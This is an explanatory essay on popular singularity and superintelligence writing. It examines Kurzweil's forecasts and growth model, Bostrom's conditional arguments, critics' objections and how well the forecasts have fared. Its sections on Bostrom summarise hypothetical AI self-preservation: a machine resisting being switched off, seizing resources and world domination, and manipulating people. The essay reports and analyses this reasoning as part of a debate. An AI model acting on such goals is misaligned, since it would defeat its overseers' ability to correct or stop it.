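# The singularity and superintelligence in popular AI writing, and whether the world is predictable enough for them

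## What do Kurzweil and Bostrom foresee?

The Singularity is a supposed period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life. Most writers who expect one think that artificial intelligence (AI), and in particular superintelligence, will bring it about. The Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) persuaded many academics and technology executives to take the subject seriously. Readers of popular books on AI will also know Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built an early machine for reading print aloud to blind people, and who has argued since the 1990s that humans will merge with the machines they make.

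Kurzweil and Bostrom both describe the coming decades in some detail, so both must assume that people can know something about them. Popular writing tends to conflate several forms of this assumption. For example, a person could doubt that anyone can date an invention thirty years ahead and still think it fairly clear what a very intelligent machine would try to do. Someone else could think that inventions can be dated that far ahead but that the machine's aims are unclear.

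### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function is undefined or irregular, as 1/x is at zero. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply it to history. In 1958 his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. Only Ulam's paraphrase survives, and it contains nothing about thinking machines.

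In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided, Good added, that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument about what would follow does not depend on the date, and readers of the later literature have to keep separating the argument from the forecast.

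*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quoted both men and joined their ideas. Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, presented the paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He saw four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so, an interface so intimate that its user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He added his own claim that science-fiction writers who seriously tried to extrapolate now met "an opaque wall across the future".

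Vinge was less certain than later summaries suggest, and he allowed that the Singularity might never come. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1993 could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s without any machine having woken up. He also suspected that improving people through networks and interfaces, which he called intelligence amplification, would be much easier than building a separate mind from nothing. Kurzweil likewise envisions amplifying human intelligence.

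### Kurzweil's timetable

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimated that a working model of human intelligence needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and 10¹³ bits of memory, and expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing by around 2020. He expected brain scanning to give scientists an effective model of the mind by the mid-2020s, and a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, by conversing so well that a judge could not tell it from a person. In the early 2030s, machines would do more computing than all living human brains together. He set the Singularity at 2045, when a thousand dollars would buy a billion times the power of every human brain alive in 2005. The timetable depends on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially.

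Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines rather than face them as a rival species. People will gradually add artificial parts to their brains, first implants and later microscopic robots, until the artificial part does most of the thinking. He also foresees copying a particular person's mind onto a computer. That takes more detail, perhaps 10¹⁹ calculations per second and 10¹⁸ bits, and he thought the technology would exist by 2040. The book divides the history of the universe into six epochs, beginning with physics and chemistry. In the last, after 2045, intelligence spreads from Earth and fills the universe.

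The sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps the main dates. Kovnat's (2024) list of the book's main points includes the forecasts that AI will reach human level by 2029 and go straight past it, and that medicine will solve ageing within five to ten years. The New Republic's rather unfriendly review, *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, quotes the forecast that "we will extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045". Kurzweil calls merging with a superintelligent AI a means to a higher end. In his view, people with backed-up brains could act on their values more reliably than people do now, and bodily failure would no longer cut their lives short.

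Kurzweil's 2005 book discusses the dangers of engineered viruses, runaway microscopic robots and AI out of control, and recommends investment in defences. About AI in particular, though, he offers reassurance through another forecast, this one about how such systems will behave. Nonbiological intelligence, he wrote, "will be embedded in our society and will reflect our values".

Kurzweil has continued to repeat and adjust his timetable. *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* (이, 2026), a South Korean newspaper report, covers his appearance at the HumanX conference in San Francisco in April 2026. He told the audience that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general abilities of a human, would arrive by 2029 at the latest. He predicted that in the early 2030s brain and AI would fuse so closely that a person could hardly tell where a thought came from, and that by the middle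 or end of that decade the connection would need no surgery. He granted that AI may put people out of work but expected the benefits to outweigh the harm. He is writing another book, due in 2029, whose title announces AGI's arrival. Later in the year, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he described putting language and purpose into a machine as "a way of us expanding who we are".

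Kurzweil has kept the same date for AGI since 1999, as he reminded the host of Science Friday in 2024, but his dates for longer life have moved. He uses the term longevity escape velocity for the point at which medical progress adds a year of life expectancy for every year a person lives. In 2016 he expected it in about 2029. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports a date of 2030 from his new book. At MIT in 2025 he said "roughly 2032", according to MIT News, and he repeated 2032 at HumanX. An older prediction fared worse. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter, recalls his 2009 claim that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. The slippage on escape velocity is milder than critics of such forecasts usually have in mind, since the date still came seven years closer between 2016 and 2026, from thirteen years away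 to six.

### Bostrom's conditionals

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives almost no dates. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) quotes the closest it comes to one: human-level machine intelligence has "a fairly sizeable chance of being developed by mid-century", and might come considerably sooner or much later. Bostrom thinks the outcomes worth weighing range from extremely good to human extinction. He concludes from this only that the topic deserves a closer look.

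Bostrom considers several paths to superintelligence. Engineers might build AI directly, run detailed computer models of human brains at high speed, connect brains to machines, or link many people and computers into one network. Parents might select or edit genes for intelligence. Bostrom expects AI to surpass the other approaches eventually, because people can copy a digital mind, edit it, and give it more memory and faster processors, none of which they can easily do with a brain. Following the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, he also suggests that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

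In Bostrom's case for danger, machines that reach roughly human level may quickly pass it. He does not rule out a slow rise, and the speed depends largely on what he calls recalcitrance, how strongly a system resists further improvement in its intelligence. If the rise is fast, one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead over all others large enough to allow complete world domination. What that project's system would do with its lead depends on its goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A mind as able as Einstein's could, without contradiction, wish only to count the blades of grass in a yard. His instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals unaltered, becoming more intelligent,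 perfecting their technology and acquiring resources.

Together, these steps make a harmless-looking goal dangerous. Even without hating anybody, a machine whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, has a reason to turn the Earth into computing equipment and to stop anyone who would switch it off. Bostrom calls the task of preventing this the control problem, and he thinks people must solve it before the first superintelligence exists, since they may get no second attempt. He illustrates this with a fable at the front of the book, in which some sparrows set out to find an owl's egg and raise the owl as a helper, but only one of them wants to work out first how to tame an owl.

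Most of Bostrom's argument is conditional. He asks what would follow if someone built a superintelligent system, its growth were fast, and its goals were slightly wrong. Brundage, who admired the book, regretted that it remains "highly tentative and caveated" in important respects, though he thought this appropriate while research was at an early stage.

Ten years later, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom took up the opposite case, in which everything has gone well. People live in what he calls a solved world, where machines can do everything that people now have to do. According to The Decoder, he is concerned with whether such a life would be rather hollow, because so much of what people now value about themselves lies in being needed. He is hopeful about the answer. Bostrom works through what would follow from this case and, as in the earlier book, does not forecast that it will happen.

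His latest contribution puts numbers into the conditionals. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette and prefers a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky operation. Suppose that people alive today have on average 40 years left. Suppose also that a superintelligence would give us medicine good enough to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or around 1,400 years. If launching the system carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching raises expected remaining life whenever

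(1 − *x*) × 1400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The figure is startling, and it leans heavily on the 1,400. Bostrom also considers a superintelligence that lengthens remaining life only from 40 years to 60. The same inequality then tolerates a risk of one in three.

Bostrom then considers when to launch superintelligence. People keep dying during any delay, but safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. For most of the parameter values he tries, the best delay is a few years at most, and long delays make sense only where the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. He suggests developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment. This analysis counts only the interests of people who already exist. In a note above the online text of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that judging what is best all things considered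 would require other factors too. The obvious one is future generations, who were at the centre of his concern in 2014.

### Where the two differ

Kurzweil predicts what will happen and when. To his credit, this lets anyone check his predictions once their dates pass, and people have been doing so for decades. Bostrom mostly describes what would happen under certain conditions, without giving dates, so his claims are harder to test. A critic has to dispute a step in the argument or wait until a superintelligence exists.

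They also differ about whether people become part of the superintelligence. Kurzweil expects it to consist largely of humans with enhanced minds, so the question of what it would do to humans hardly comes up. Bostrom treats connecting brains to machines as one of several paths to superintelligence, and not the most likely. He describes superintelligence as a separate agent whose goals somebody has to get right.

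Kurzweil and Bostrom are now closer, at least in tone. A reader could mistake the hopes of rejuvenation in Bostrom's 2026 paper for Kurzweil's. But Bostrom keeps the probability of catastrophe in his formula and treats its value as open to argument, while Kurzweil expects the good to prevail.

Neither Kurzweil nor Bostrom holds Vinge's view that nobody can predict what will happen after superhuman intelligence arrives. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007 that writers were using "singularity" for incompatible ideas, and Kurzweil was his example. Kurzweil draws smooth curves past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which is inconsistent with Vinge's view.

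### The ideas in later popular writing

The best-known recent statement of the hopeful view is *The Gentle Singularity* by Sam Altman (2025), who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Altman writes that "the takeoff has started". Much of the essay repeats Kurzweil's ideas. Progress is "one smooth curve" that looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back, and "the merge happens slowly". The essay also echoes Good's idea of machines that improve themselves. Researchers already use AI to do AI research faster, which Altman calls a larval version of such a system. He expects that systems that reach novel insights will likely arrive in 2026, that robots that do tasks in the physical world might arrive in 2027, and that intelligence and energy will become abundant in the 2030s.

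Altman is also more open than Kurzweil about the limits of his view. He writes that nobody knows how far beyond human level machines can go, and that it is hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035. Yet he is fairly confident that this progress will feel "impressive but manageable". It is not clear how anyone could know that without knowing more about how far the progress will go. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi objected that Altman's essay tries to persuade readers that everything will be fine, when by default it will not be.

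Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares continue the other line of argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Bostrom, they think superintelligence would almost certainly bring doom, and they want nations to ban advanced AI worldwide, along with the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They start from premises similar to those of *Superintelligence* but foresee nearly always the same outcome, while Bostrom considered a wide range. Bostrom, who did the most to spread the worry, now replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, only more slowly.

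In 2026 some technologists began to say that the singularity was already happening. Altman said in July that "we are now in the singularity", and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. This is a weaker notion than the older one, because it describes only a period of very fast change that people can live through and comment on, with no point beyond which they cannot see what comes next.

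### Four assumptions

Kurzweil and Bostrom both base their visions on assumptions about what is predictable. They differ in which assumptions they need and how strong those must be, so it helps to consider each assumption separately.

Kurzweil says openly that technology's course can be forecast. In a passage that The New Republic quotes, he writes that humanity is reaching "the steep part of a fifty-year-old exponential trend". His predictions for 2029 and 2045 depend on that trend, just as Altman's essay depends on a smooth curve. Bostrom needs to assume much less, only that superintelligence is possible and that the chance of it within a relevant time is more than negligible. The delay recommended in his 2026 paper also depends on how fast safety research lowers the risk, but he does not claim to know that rate. He tries many values and reports what each would imply.

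Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence's conduct can be foreseen in outline. In Brundage's summary, certain sub-goals would be "instrumentally valuable for a wide variety of agents", whatever their final goals. Bostrom predicts only what most of a superintelligence's plans would have in common, not which plan it would choose. Kurzweil needs the assumption too, though he is seldom criticized for it, because his belief that AI will reflect our values is also a prediction of conduct. Yudkowsky and Soares need a strong form of it, because their near-certainty of doom leaves little chance that a machine will behave better than expected. If Vinge's wall is real, it blocks both the optimistic and the pessimistic predictions.

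**The world is regular enough for a superintelligence to plan far ahead.** In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) write that it is "often implicitly assumed" that a superintelligence's power will be practically unbounded, and they trace this assumption to a belief that the world is thoroughly predictable. They were working for AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI. They are describing a general attitude and do not quote Bostrom as holding it. Bostrom makes the more modest claim that a well-designed superintelligence could "advise us on the likely consequences of world-scale decisions". His takeover scenario requires a system whose plans succeed against opposition often enough to matter. It is unclear how far ahead such a system would have to see, and it may not be very far. Kurzweil relies on predictability in a narrower area. He told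 his MIT audience that simulated "digital trials" will replace medical trials on people, which can only work if a computer can predict what a drug does in a human body.

Kurzweil's forecast depends on the assumption that a human mind can be modelled. He compares a mind to a picture file, which looks the same on a floppy disk as on a USB stick if the ones and zeros are the same. He says a major research project of the next two decades will be "figuring out what level of brain emulation is ...", which assumes that some level is. Emulation here means running a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as the brain would. Bostrom treats this as one possible path to superintelligence, and in 2026 he lists copying minds onto computers among the more radical possibilities that his argument does not require. His argument may still require human behaviour to be somewhat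 predictable, because a machine that got its way by manipulating people would have to predict how they respond to what it tells them. Heninger and Johnson think such manipulation becomes harder if some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable. But predicting people well enough to persuade them is a much smaller task than copying a person, so evidence that people can't be copied would not settle whether a machine could persuade them.

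### Determinism and the Laplacean predictor

The idea that enough intelligence could foresee anything is old. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces of nature and the exact state of every object at one instant, and could analyse it all to compute the future. For such an intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Philosophers often call it Laplace's demon, but a plainer name is the Laplacean predictor.

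The picture takes its force from determinism, the doctrine that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time. Write *s*(0) for the exact state of the world now and *s*(*t*) for its state after a time *t*. Determinism holds that there is a rule *F* such that

*s*(*t*) = *F*ₜ(*s*(0)).

The formula shows that a rule exists, but not whether anyone could use it. It therefore doesn't support the conclusion that a clever enough being could predict everything.

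A real predictor has a measurement *m*, which differs from *s*(0) by some error, and a best theory *G*, which resembles *F* but may be slightly off. It must finish calculating *G*ₜ(*m*) before the time *t* is up, on a computer that is itself part of the world. The prediction is useful if *G*ₜ(*m*) is close enough to *s*(*t*). Determinism does not guarantee any of this, nor does it guarantee that a small initial error will stay small. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so the error soon makes the forecast useless. Heninger and Johnson explain that exact knowledge of such a system would give an exact prediction, but approximate knowledge gives an approximate prediction only for a short time. The balls in a lottery drum, for example, obey the same laws of mechanics as the planets, but people cannot predict which ones will be drawn.

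A process can also be predictable in some respects without being deterministic. Standard quantum theory gives no way to tell when a particular radium atom will decay, even for someone who knows everything about the atom. Yet physicists can say with great confidence that about half the atoms in a sample will have decayed after 1,600 years. Heninger and Johnson note that even where chaos makes the exact motion impossible to forecast, one can sometimes reliably predict its statistics. So whether the universe is deterministic, a question they deliberately set aside, matters less here than it first seems. It is more useful to ask which quantity someone wants to predict, how precisely, and how far ahead.

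Laplace did not think anyone would ever have the intellect he described. In the same essay on probability, he says that the human mind, despite its success in astronomy, will always remain "infinitely removed" from such an intelligence. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would also be removed from it. Bostrom's definition requires only that a system greatly exceed human performance, so where humans perform very poorly, a system could meet that requirement and still perform poorly. It might follow the balls in the drum for several more collisions than any person could and still be unable to predict which number comes out.

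## Can technology be forecast from past trends?

Kurzweil claims that a few overall quantities, especially the amount of computing a fixed sum of money buys, follow curves regular enough to extend for decades. He does not claim to know which company will build which machine. Because his claim is about totals rather than exact states, chaos alone does not refute it. Whether it holds depends on why the curves have been regular so far and whether that cause will last.

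### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that evolutionary processes, including technological progress, speed up exponentially because each stage produces tools for the next. Their rate multiplies by a constant factor in each equal period of time. DNA gave living things a way to record what had worked, which sped up later evolution, and computers help engineers design better computers. Kurzweil adds that people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows. Any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, but he expects a new method, or "paradigm", to take over each time.

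Kurzweil's best evidence comes from 49 calculating machines of the twentieth century. He calculated how many instructions per second each machine provided per thousand dollars, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

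He generalizes from computing to technology as a whole. He thinks the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A rate that doubles every ten years adds up to roughly 15,000 years' worth over a century, but the larger figure fits his view that the doublings will themselves come faster. A bigger problem than the arithmetic is that nobody has a way to measure a year of progress that two people could agree on, as they can with calculations per second per thousand dollars.

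### Kurzweil's equations

The essay includes a small mathematical model of computing. *V* is the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost. *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build them, *t* is time, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. Kurzweil first assumes that power is proportional to knowledge:

*V* = *C*₁*W*.

He then assumes that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the power available:

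*W* = *C*₂ ∫ *V* d*t*.

Together these make knowledge grow at the rate *C*₁*C*₂*W*, in proportion to the knowledge that already exists. Money at compound interest grows the same way. If there is some knowledge to start with, both *W* and *V* grow exponentially, with a constant doubling time.

But the 49 machines had a doubling time that got shorter. Kurzweil therefore adds *N*, the amount that people spend on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially too. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to all the computing that people pay for:

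*W* = *C*₂ ∫ *NV* d*t*.

Knowledge then grows by a fraction *C*₁*C*₂*N* per unit of time. Since *N* grows exponentially, so does this growth rate, and the result is a double exponential. Kurzweil's own algebra goes slightly wrong here. The solution in the essay has an exponent proportional to *t*², which would make the growth rate rise in a straight line. The slip does little harm, because his assumptions do lead to a double exponential, and so does the curve that he fits to the machines. If *x* is the number of centuries since 1900, a thousand dollars buys 10 to the power *y* calculations per second, where

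*y* = 6 × 3.4ˣ − 11.

Kurzweil's curve for the computing power that a thousand dollars buys has a doubling time of about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2050. To place the human brain on the curve, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He predicted that a thousand dollars would buy that much computing power around 2023, and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049.

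Kurzweil points out that even a large error in his estimate of the brain's computing power would move these dates by only a few years. He is right, as long as the trend holds. If the brain is ten times more powerful than he thought, the dates slip by a little over three years when computing doubles every year, but by 33 years when it doubles every ten.

In Kurzweil's model, the constant *C*₂ means that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of useful knowledge, as measured by *W*, however much people have already discovered. Growth is faster than exponential only because spending, *N*, keeps rising. If spending levelled off, growth would be exponential, and if useful ideas also became harder to find, it would be slower still. Kurzweil assumes that neither will happen soon enough to matter, which the equations can't establish.

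### Unpredictable projects, predictable totals

Kurzweil (2006) accepts that inventions depend on luck, stubborn individuals, and companies that may go bankrupt, but argues that a vast number of unpredictable projects add up to a predictable outcome. He compares them to the molecules in a gas. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, yet the laws of thermodynamics describe trillions of trillions of them very precisely. He was ready to give figures "likely to be correct" for the cost of computing in 2010, the cost of reading a unit of DNA in 2012, and the resolution of brain scans in 2014.

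Overall progress can be more predictable than the individual projects that contribute to it. Suppose that 10,000 projects each contribute something, and that the standard deviation of each project's result is 100 per cent of the expected result. If the projects are independent, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and the standard deviation of the average is 100 per cent divided by the square root of 10,000, or 1 per cent.

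Now suppose that the projects have a slight tendency to do well or badly together. Write *n* for the number of projects and *ρ* for the correlation between any two of them, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they rise and fall in step. The relative spread of the average becomes

√(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*ρ*).

With *ρ* at only 0.01, the spread rises from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent, and even a million projects would leave it there. The average of 10,000 projects with this correlation varies about as much as the average of 99 independent ones. A correlation this small would be very hard to notice by comparing two projects. It might arise because, unlike molecules in a gas, thousands of projects can be held up at once by a war, a shortage of chips or a new regulation.

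The analogy also has a deeper weakness. Averaging explains why a total is smooth, but a smooth curve can still bend. *More Everything Forever* (2025), by the science journalist Adam Becker, describes an example in its second chapter, *Machines of Loving Grace*. In 1960, researchers at the University of Illinois noticed that the world's population had been growing faster than any exponential for two thousand years. They extended the curve and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. They were joking, and knew that the trend would end soon. Annual population growth peaked at 2.2 per cent in 1963 and had fallen to 0.9 per cent by 2023.

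World population is the result of more separate human decisions than almost any other total, yet its trend didn't last. Conditions changed for a large part of humanity, and the average changed with them. With a gas, physicists also have laws that relate its pressure to its temperature and volume, so they can work out what happens when conditions change. Kurzweil's analogy needs the law of accelerating returns to do the same for technology, so it assumes the law and can't also be evidence for it.

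### Milestones and the view from the present

For technology in general, Kurzweil relies on a list of milestones, from the first cells to the computer, in which the gaps shrink from billions of years to a few years. Becker suspects that the gaps shrink because of the way people remember. He borrows a game from the critic Chuck Klosterman, in which players name one real person from each century, working backwards. Most people manage the last two centuries easily and get stuck around the fifteenth. Plenty happened earlier, but people know less about it, so anyone who lists the great events of history will tend to include more recent ones.

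Kurzweil's choices partly support this suspicion. His biological milestones mostly lead up to human beings, as if evolution had been heading toward us. His technological milestones leave out gunpowder, Newton's physics, the germ theory of disease and the railway, none of which fits the pattern. He also treats the whole Industrial Revolution as a single point, though listing its inventions separately would make the trend much noisier.

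Kurzweil found the same acceleration in milestones from fifteen different sources, so it doesn't merely reflect his own taste. But people who look back from roughly the same date, with the same patchy records of the distant past, will tend to make the same omissions. Their lists are correlated, like the projects, so they are much weaker evidence than fifteen independent checks would be.

Kurzweil's best-known chart plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time from that milestone to the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies by ten. The points fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present. Such a line can easily appear even if history isn't accelerating. For example, if one person in 1800 and another in 2026 each recalled events from about 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years before, both would get such a line by plotting them.

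| How long ago | Date, seen from 2026 | Date, seen from 1800 | Time to the next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1026 | 800 | 900 years |
| 100 years | 1926 | 1700 | 90 years |
| 10 years | 2016 | 1790 | 9 years |

In every row the gap is nine-tenths of the distance from the observer, so both people draw the same straight line. Each would conclude that history was speeding up towards their own lifetime. They get this result because they chose different events, and each chose fewer per century the further back they looked.

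The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar argument in 2006, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, where he called the singularity a phantom that moves with the observer. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended Kurzweil's line, which stopped some decades earlier, to his own day and found that it put the singularity there. Kelly added that ordinary exponential curves produce the same effect. On a linear scale, an exponential looks nearly vertical wherever the chart ends. When someone extends the chart, the part that had looked vertical flattens out, and the curve looks nearly vertical at the new end instead.

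Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He said a straight line can be extended only if time is on a linear scale and the other quantity is on a logarithmic one. He agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but said its effects differ. His example was the internet, which took three years to grow from 10,000 computers to 80,000, and later took three years to grow from 10 million to 80 million. Only a few thousand scientists cared about the earlier growth, but the later growth changed how people lived.

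Kurzweil is right about the axes, and his example of the internet is a good answer to Kelly's claim that the singularity is a phantom. A quantity can pass a level that matters to people even if its curve has no special point. But Kurzweil now says the milestone chart was only ever meant to show that change has sped up, and it is weak evidence even for that, given how the milestones were chosen. To predict dates, he has to rely on measured trends such as the price of computing.

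### S-curves and the cost of the next doubling

Nothing physical grows exponentially forever. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess supposes that each doubling in the pace of change takes half as long as the one before: 14 years, then 7, then 3.5. After about 27 years, a doubling would take roughly eight hours, and all the technological change of the twentieth century would fit into a working day. This result is a good reason not to take some of Kurzweil's looser statements literally. The argument does not apply to his equations, because in them the doubling time shrinks much more slowly and growth always stays finite.

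A more realistic picture is the S-curve, which climbs exponentially at first and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. In its simplest form, the logistic curve, a quantity *q* with a ceiling *K* grows at the relative rate

*r*(1 − *q*/*K*),

where *r* is the rate at the start. When *q* has reached 1 per cent of its ceiling, it is growing only 1 per cent more slowly than a pure exponential. Early data therefore reveal very little about where the ceiling is, and a forecaster who fits an exponential to them will find that it fits beautifully.

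Kurzweil accepts that Moore's law is an S-curve. He believes that successive S-curves join into one long exponential, because a new paradigm arrives as the old one levels off. Critics compare this growth to that of rabbits, which multiply in a new habitat until the food runs out. He answers that an evolutionary process draws on its own accumulated results and on the variety around it, and that neither is likely to run out this century. In computing, he can point to four earlier shifts from one paradigm to the next.

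Becker replies that nothing guarantees a fifth handover from one technology to the next. The philosopher Karl Popper raised a general form of this doubt when he argued that we cannot know today what we will discover only tomorrow. Becker's strongest example is the top speed of human travel. The record passed from horses to trains, cars, aeroplanes and then rockets, rising exponentially through much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. On 26 May 1969, the crew of Apollo 10 reached almost 40,000 kilometres per hour on the way back from the Moon. In his book, published 56 years later, Becker wrote that no one had gone faster. Here too there had been four successful handovers, but progress stopped because the next step was too difficult and expensive. Kurzweil could answer that rockets are not information technology, where he finds the trends most exact. That would defend his forecast for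 computing, but he says that his law applies to all technology.

Moore's law has partly held. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer who co-invented the type of transistor used in advanced chips, told Becker that the cost of each transistor has recently gone up, which ends the law in the form that matters most to Kurzweil. The number of transistors in a chip package is still rising exponentially, because manufacturers now stack them vertically. Kurzweil correctly predicted that engineers would build chips in three dimensions, but he expected them to use carbon nanotubes, which have not replaced silicon.

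The most serious evidence against the law is that these doublings have required more and more research effort. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but the research effort needed to keep up that pace grew 18-fold, according to economists at Stanford and MIT whose work Becker describes. They also found that research effort across the American economy has to double every 13 years just to keep income per person growing steadily.

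Kurzweil predicts that a technology's success will attract more resources, so the 18-fold rise fits his theory. But in his model, extra resources also make growth faster. If *N* had risen 18-fold while everything else stayed the same, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold too. The comparison is loose, because *N* stands for spending on computation and the economists counted research. Still, effort rose greatly and growth did not accelerate, which suggests that *C*₂ was falling. The growth was exponential, but sustaining it took more and more money and researchers, and it can continue only while people can keep adding them.

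More computing power also doesn't always bring proportionally better results. Becker cites 2022 research from MIT and the University of Brasilia, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvement in weather forecasting, protein folding, oil exploration, chess and Go. Linear improvement can still be substantial, depending on the scale used to measure it. In chess, a steady gain in rating is enough to go from beating amateurs to beating everyone. Even so, Kurzweil's forecast about intelligence doesn't follow directly from his curve, which measures calculations.

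### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, thought this gap would delay human-level AI until well after 2045. He and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made this argument in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011, and AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks it into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively.

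Allen and Greaves instead expected progress to slow because of what they called the complexity brake. They argued that the more closely scientists study a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, so each further step takes longer. Copying a brain's structure would not solve this problem, in their view. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts their comparison with a bird, whose flight could not be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone.

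In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying, and had ignored its arguments. One of these arguments appears in Kurzweil's earlier reply to Kelly, where he argued that the brain's design is in the genome, which takes up only 30 to 100 million bytes once its repetitions are compressed. He concluded that the design must be about a billion times simpler than the finished brain appears to be, with its trillions of connections.

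This does show that building a brain doesn't require an enormous set of instructions. But Allen's brake is a claim about how long it takes scientists to work out what a system does, and that can take very long even when the instructions are short. The genome works only inside a living cell, whose chemistry interprets it, and a brain also needs years of experience before it can do much. The 100 million bytes leave out the information that the cell and experience supply.

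Much of this quarrel turned out to be irrelevant to how AI developed. The language models of the 2020s came from training large artificial neural networks on huge amounts of text, which is closest to Allen's remaining option of building something from scratch. They could be developed even if neuroscience was as slow as Allen feared. The progress Kurzweil predicted came mainly by a route he had mentioned in 2001, when he imagined large neural networks that would learn by reading the world's literature, but he had considered reverse engineering the brain the "most compelling scenario".

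### How the forecasts have fared

Kurzweil has published so many dated predictions that it should be possible to score him. In early 2010 he scored 108 predictions about 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). According to *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, by the science journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil judged 89 entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. He rated three partially correct, two about ten years early and one simply wrong. His score is therefore 82 per cent, or 94 per cent if the "essentially correct" predictions count. Another of his assessments from 2010 gave 86 per cent, the figure people usually quote. Becker notes that some independent estimates have been much lower.

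Rennie examined individual predictions rather than computing a rival percentage. He compared their exact wording with the world of 2010 and asked how much foresight each had needed. Kurzweil had said in 2005 that computers would "disappear" by 2010 into clothing and surroundings, with images written directly onto the retina. If this meant only that small devices would spread, the prediction had largely come true before he made it, since the BlackBerry smartphone came out in 2002. Admirers also credit him with foreseeing in 1990 that ordinary people would use computer networks every day, but by 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers and talk to strangers.

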